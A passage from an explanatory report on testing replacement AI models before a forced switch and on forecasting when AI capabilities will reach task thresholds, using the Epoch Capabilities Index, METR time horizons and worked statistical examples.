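To test a replacement, the company should first adapt the prompt to the new model, then run the old and new models on the same requests and compare the results case by case. If the answers are short, such as a category or a yes or no, staff only need to examine the requests on which the two models disagree. With 9% gains and 6% regressions, they would examine about 200 of 1,300 requests, plus any that both models get wrong in different ways.

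When the vendor is withdrawing the old model, the company doesn't need proof that the new one is better, only reasonable certainty that it isn't much worse. Suppose the two are in fact equally good and differ on 12% of requests. Ruling out a loss of 3 points or more, with a 5% risk of error and 80% power, then takes

(1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.12 / 0.03² ≈ 820 requests

The test uses 1.645 instead of 1.96 because only a loss matters here. If the test doesn't rule out such a loss, the company can try another prompt or another vendor's model while the old version is still available.

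Many teams test less formally. In Vercel's *State of AI*, a survey of developers, 70% of respondents checked outputs by hand, 34% used automated tests and 15% had no formal evaluation. When they decided on a release, more than half relied mainly on experience and 19% mainly on measurements. Checking a few dozen answers by hand can reveal a broken output format but will usually miss a 3-point loss.

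A gradual rollout limits the damage from problems that the test missed. The company sends a small share of its requests to the new model and the rest to the old one, and compares the results. With 100,000 requests a month, 5% is about 170 a day. If the old model fails on 8% of requests and the new one on 12%, the company needs about 540 requests on the new model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which takes a little over three days. In that time, the new model would cause about 20 extra failures, compared with more than 400 if the company had switched all its requests at once.

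With a 1% share, the same comparison would take 16 days. These figures assume the company soon learns whether an answer was right. If it has to wait for complaints, it should keep the old version available longer.

If the new model does worse, the company returns to the old one, which is called a rollback. To do this, the company needs the old model to still be available and has to keep the old prompt and settings, since the new ones may not suit the old model.

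Medical devices are one field with formal rules for such updates. In December 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration published guidance on predetermined change control plans for devices that use AI. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they could bring. If the agency authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can later make those changes without a new application.

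This works best for manufacturers who control their own models. A company that builds on another vendor's general model can't describe changes the vendor hasn't announced, but it can decide in advance which tests any successor has to pass. Other companies can do the same without a regulator. Setting the pass mark before anyone sees the results also makes it harder for a company to accept a disappointing successor just because a deadline is close.

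### When one good model is enough

For many companies, most of this testing would be a waste of money. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the best models of Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 Elo points of each other in March 2026, based on votes by human users. With a gap that size, users would prefer the first-place model's answer to the fourth-place model's about 53% of the time.

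Customers also often choose models that aren't among the best. In *Model Release Exhaustion*, Tunguz (2026) calculated that 84% of the tokens on OpenRouter go to models below the state of the art. The six models that process most of these tokens offer about 77% of the leading models' performance, at 2.5% of the price of Claude Fable 5.

The argument is stronger at low volumes. With 1,000 requests a month instead of 100,000, a 3-point gain is worth $15 a month, and a $6,000 revalidation would take 33 years to pay for itself. The formula for the best interval gives almost six years, much longer than vendors keep a model available. A company with this volume should pick a model with a good reputation and a reasonable price, and pin it until the vendor retires it.

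The argument is weaker for expensive or difficult work. On the Rails tasks, Fable 5.1 costs $1.14 more per run than GLM 5.3 Flash and solves 9.5 more runs out of 100, or about $12 per additional solved task. If the measured difference is real, Fable is worth the price whenever a failure takes up more than about ten minutes of a programmer's time. Spending on the large platforms suggests that many buyers make a similar choice. On OpenRouter, open-weight models processed 73% of the tokens in one week of November, but closed-weight models still account for nearly three quarters of spending.

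Neither usage figures nor votes on general questions can show that a cheap model is good enough for a particular task. GPT-5 Mini, a respectable model, graded search results 20 points less accurately than its predecessor did with the same prompt. Even a small company should therefore run a short test when it adopts a model and again before a forced replacement. Fifty requests will usually reveal a drop that large, if both versions answer the same requests and tend to fail on the same ones.

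## What unstable rankings mean for forecasting when capabilities arrive

Suppose no current model checks insurance claims well, and a forecaster wants to know when one will get 80% of them right. The question can mean three different things:

- when any model will reach 80%
- which vendor's model will get there first
- when a particular product will get there, such as the model an insurer already uses

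Rank flips hardly affect the date when at least one model can do a task. If the two best models trade places at checking insurance claims, that date still depends on the higher of their two scores. But the flip changes which vendor is first, and it can delay an insurer by months if the model it uses turns out to be unusually weak at claims.

It used to be easier to predict which vendor would reach a capability first. Mantell and Stewart reported in July 2026 that GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. In 2023, OpenAI was a reasonable guess for almost any task. Now that the typical leader keeps first place for five to seven weeks, a forecast for next year can't rely on the current leader.

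### From an index to a date

A forecast for any model can start from a general index:

1. Project the index. The highest ECI score was 173 on November 25, 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that the best score rises by 14 points a year. After t years it should be 173 + 14t.
2. Fit a curve that turns an index score into a score on the task, using models that have both. Epoch AI publishes S-shaped curves of this kind for its benchmarks. Suppose the curve for claims is σ(0.2 × (index − 176)), with the same function σ as in the ECI equation. The best current model should then score σ(−0.6), or 35%.
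3. Find the index score at which the curve reaches the threshold s. It is 176 + ln(s/(1 − s))/0.2, which gives 182.9 for a threshold of 80%.
4. Divide the remaining distance by the rate of progress: (182.9 − 173)/14 = 0.71 years, or 8.5 months. The forecast date is August 2027.

The forecast depends on the starting score. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, and adding 14 points a year gives 169 for late November, below the latest leader's 173. Starting from 169 would move the forecast to late November 2027. The latest leader may be ahead of the trend because progress has sped up or because that release was unusually good, and one score isn't enough to tell which.

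### What a residual costs in months

A residual, the gap between a model's actual and predicted scores, converts directly into time when it is expressed in index points:

delay in months = 12 × residual / annual progress

If a model is 5 index points worse at claims than its general score suggests, it will reach the threshold 4.3 months late, given a gain of 14 points a year (12 × 5/14 = 4.3).

If the forecaster knows the residual only in percentage points of the task score, the delay also depends on the threshold. On the example curve, a model that scores 70% instead of the predicted 80% is 2.7 index points behind and needs 2.3 months to catch up. A model that scores 85% instead of 95% is 6 index points behind and needs 5.2 months to catch up.

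A residual of 5 points is realistic. The ECI has a median correlation of r = 0.90 with the benchmarks it contains, so the standard deviation of the residuals is √(1 − r²)/r = 0.48 times that of the index. That is almost 10 points across all models since 2023, whose index scores have a standard deviation of 20, and it would be about 5 points if the tested models had half that spread. Part of the residual is sampling error, but tasks outside the index probably have larger residuals.

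In long forecasts, uncertainty about the rate of progress causes more error than the residuals do. Ho and colleagues estimated the rate at 0.55 units a year on their original scale, where a unit is about 24 ECI points, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Using either end of the interval instead of 0.55 shifts a one-year forecast by two to three months and a three-year forecast by six to eight. A 5-point residual shifts either forecast by about four months.

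For a given product, several delays add up. Suppose the insurer's model is 3 points behind the leader on the index and another 5 points below the curve at checking claims. These 8 points amount to a delay of 6.9 months. If the vendor releases a model every 60 days, the insurer waits another month on average for the release that crosses the threshold. It should expect to reach 80% about eight months after the date forecast from the general trend, or later if a successor gets worse at claims.

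### Why several contenders bring the date forward

The curve predicts the score of a typical model with a given index score. If several vendors have models that strong, one of them will probably be better than typical at the task, and the date when a model first crosses the threshold depends only on that one.

Suppose three models have the same index score and independent, normally distributed residuals X, Y and Z with a standard deviation of 1. The average distance between two such residuals is 2/√π = 1.13. The distances |X − Y|, |Y − Z| and |X − Z| add up to twice the distance from the lowest residual to the highest, so that distance averages 3 × 1.13/2 = 1.69. Since the distribution is symmetric around zero, the highest residual is on average half of this above zero:

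expected best of three = 3/(2√π) ≈ 0.85

With a standard deviation of 5 index points, the best of three models is 4.2 points above the curve, and the first success comes 3.6 months earlier than a forecast based on the index.

| Equally strong models | Expected best residual (standard deviations) | Months earlier, if one standard deviation is 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.4 |
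| 3 | 0.85 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.6 |

The residuals are unlikely to be fully independent. If all vendors neglect insurance claims, all their models will fall below the curve together, and having more contenders won't help. If the residuals have a correlation of c, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − c), so a correlation of 0.5 reduces a gain of 3.6 months to about 2.5. Adding the gain to a forecast extrapolated from past record scores on the task itself would count it twice, because every record already comes from the best contender.

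More contenders bring the date forward but make the winner harder to predict. Each of three equal models has a one-in-three chance of being best at the task. Again with a standard deviation of 5 points, a 2-point lead on the index, which is typical for a new ECI leader, raises the leader's chance only to 45%, and a 5-point lead raises it only to 63%. Release order adds more uncertainty, since a vendor can be first just by releasing its next model a month before the others.

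In late 2025, Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models, from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of each other, which is 5 ECI points or four to five months of progress. A typical residual was large enough to put the tenth model ahead of the first on a particular task.

### How well the ECI method forecasts

Ho and colleagues used the index to predict benchmark scores, where some of the errors varied by vendor, and also to predict time horizons, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model should complete half the time. They fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, where the index explained 85% of the variance. Single benchmarks explained less, with a median of 62% among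 the 18 that had enough data. SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench predicted horizons worse than using the average did.

The fitted formula, with C for capability and the result in minutes, is

time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

For GPT-5, with a C of 2.65, the formula gives a time horizon of about three hours. METR measured 2 hours and 17 minutes. If C grows by 0.55 units a year, the formula implies that the time horizon doubles about every four months, so the difference is less than two months of progress.

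Ho and colleagues extend the trend by three years and forecast a capability of about 4.4 for October 2028. They forecast a time horizon of 17 weeks for the same date, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The interval is wide partly because the time horizon grows exponentially with capability. An error of 0.1 units in capability, about two months of progress, changes the horizon by 45%.

The researchers also checked what the same method would have predicted in September 2024, which they chose because it was the worst case for the method. Reasoning models arrived that month, and every model that later raised the record was one of them. The method would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress.

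A forecast that looks only slightly wrong about capability can be far wrong about when that capability arrives. Epoch AI earlier estimated progress at about 8 ECI points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. If the best score had risen 8 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130 in June 2024, it would have reached 147.5 in August 2026. OpenAI's o3-pro reached that score in June 2025, 14 months earlier.

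The pace may have changed again. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment, which found that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did until October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the recent trend on Anthropic's internal version of the index at 29 points a year. If the whole field moved at that pace, the claims forecast would move from August to late March 2027, and a 5-point residual would shift the date by only two months instead of four.

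A change in the pace of progress is hard to confirm quickly. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations in which the pace had not changed.

### METR's time horizons

Forecasters can also use time horizons, which don't require a general index. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons double about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. The best public models reached 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. If that figure also doubles every 3.6 months, a horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, is 2.6 doublings, or about nine months, away.

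A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase per year. *METR Time Horizons* described the same pace earlier in 2026 and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. The November figure shows no slowdown yet.

Errors in the time horizon also shift forecast dates. METR's original analysis treated the human completion times as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added uncertainty in those times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the completion times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At 3.6 months per doubling, that equals 4.3 months, about as much as a 5-point residual.

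Time horizons have become harder to measure as models have improved. METR's previous set of tasks had few long ones, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours with those tasks are unreliable. Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range equivalent to 13 months of progress.

Longer tasks are a partial solution, but human completion times for them are expensive to collect because each task takes people days. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR already lacked valid human times for 29% of the 228 tasks in its previous set and used an expert's value instead. They also found that a doubling of the time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally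 hard for AI models, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes, but it may not do so for tasks that take weeks.

These measurement problems can make it hard to tell whether a forecast was right. In January, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with 40 hours as the 80th percentile. In March, after the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already seemed much too conservative. METR's November estimate of 27 hours is close to the original prediction, but the tasks had changed in between, so it isn't clear whether the January forecast was right or the new tasks are harder than old tasks of the same length.

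### Tasks that no vendor trains for

The calculation assumes that performance on a task improves along with the index, which is least certain for tasks that vendors don't train for. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined: the ECI, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics index. On these three, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models.

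The exception was WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Models get five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. A single straight line fitted their progress best. The evidence is limited because only about a year of data predates reasoning models. But if the difference is real, a curve fitted to older models would have predicted WeirdML scores that were too high by a growing margin.

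The tasks on which progress sped up have answers a program can check, which also makes them suitable for reinforcement learning. METR's November update added tasks that require judgement, and models did worse on them. The models produced no useful designs when asked to create new AI evaluations, in the view of METR's staff, and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

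A delay on a neglected task can also end suddenly, as it did when GPT-6 Astra passed the human median on Epoch's board-game test.

### Thresholds near 100%

The insurer may need 99% accuracy rather than 80%. S-shaped curves flatten near the top, so the last few percentage points take a long time, and the forecast depends heavily on how steep the curve is. These are the waiting times in the claims example for two slopes:

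| Threshold | Slope 0.2 | Slope 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 months | 2.6 months |
| 80% | 8.5 months | 10.5 months |
| 95% | 15 months | 19 months |
| 99% | 22 months | 29 months |

The two curves predict scores of 35% and 39% for the best current model. A few test results near that level can't show which curve is more accurate, but the curves' predicted dates for a model reaching 99% differ by about seven months.

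Ho and colleagues point out that when most models score near zero on a new benchmark, the fitted curve tends to make the benchmark look harder than it is. The forecast date will then be too late. Errors in the benchmark make the forecast too early. If 2% of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 98%, so it never reaches 99%, whatever date was forecast.

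METR doesn't report a 99% time horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result considerably. The 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends, so METR expects horizons at higher reliability levels to do the same, but that is an extrapolation.

### When the benchmark isn't the job

A model can cross the threshold on a benchmark long before it can do the work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people and knowledge of earlier decisions. METR therefore compares its 2-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer, rather than someone who already knows the project, could do in two hours. The Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects, is closer to real work. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the ECI but completed only about 16% of those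 projects.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from the ECI with horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which means a delay of about 18 months if the horizon on real work also doubles every 3.6 months. Naam found that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the estimates did, so the delay would be longer than 18 months and increasing.

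The comparison may exaggerate the gap because real requests can include impossible tasks, and a few of these are enough to shorten an 80% horizon considerably. Naam also had no comparable data from Anthropic. Still, the gap is too large to ignore in a forecast about employment or office work.

Even on METR's own tasks, a model's time horizon is a poor predictor of success on any single one. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Finding out whether a model can do a particular two-hour task therefore requires testing it on that task.

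### Smooth trends and uneven abilities

The argument for relying on general trends is that uneven performance across tasks mostly affects when a capability arrives, not whether it does. Different tests give similar rates of progress. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates a doubling time of 4.8 months, close to METR's, although it puts Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 38 hours, compared with METR's 12. METR also found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different levels, and expects horizons for economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a hundredfold difference means a delay of two years. That delay matters much more to a company signing a one-year contract than to a government planning for the next decade.

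Uneven abilities can also delay when a model can do a job, because jobs usually combine several abilities and the weakest necessary one has to be good enough. If a job has three equally difficult parts with independent residuals, a model's weakest part will on average be 0.85 standard deviations below the trend, as far below it as the best of three contenders is above it on a single task. With a residual standard deviation of 5 points, this delays the job by 3.6 months for a single model. Having three contenders removes most of that delay, unless all of them are weak at the same part, as they may be when a job depends on judgement that is hard to train.

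The disagreement is largely about whether a task's delay stays constant. If it does, a forecaster can measure it once and add it to the trend. METR's results in other fields suggest that this often works, while Naam's comparison and the lack of acceleration on WeirdML suggest that the delay grows for some work.

Forecasters can check this by testing several generations of models on the same task. If each new model is about five months behind the general trend, they can keep using the index. If the delay grows, they should estimate the rate of progress on that task separately. In the claims example, if performance improved half as fast as the index, it would reach 80% in April 2028 instead of August 2027.
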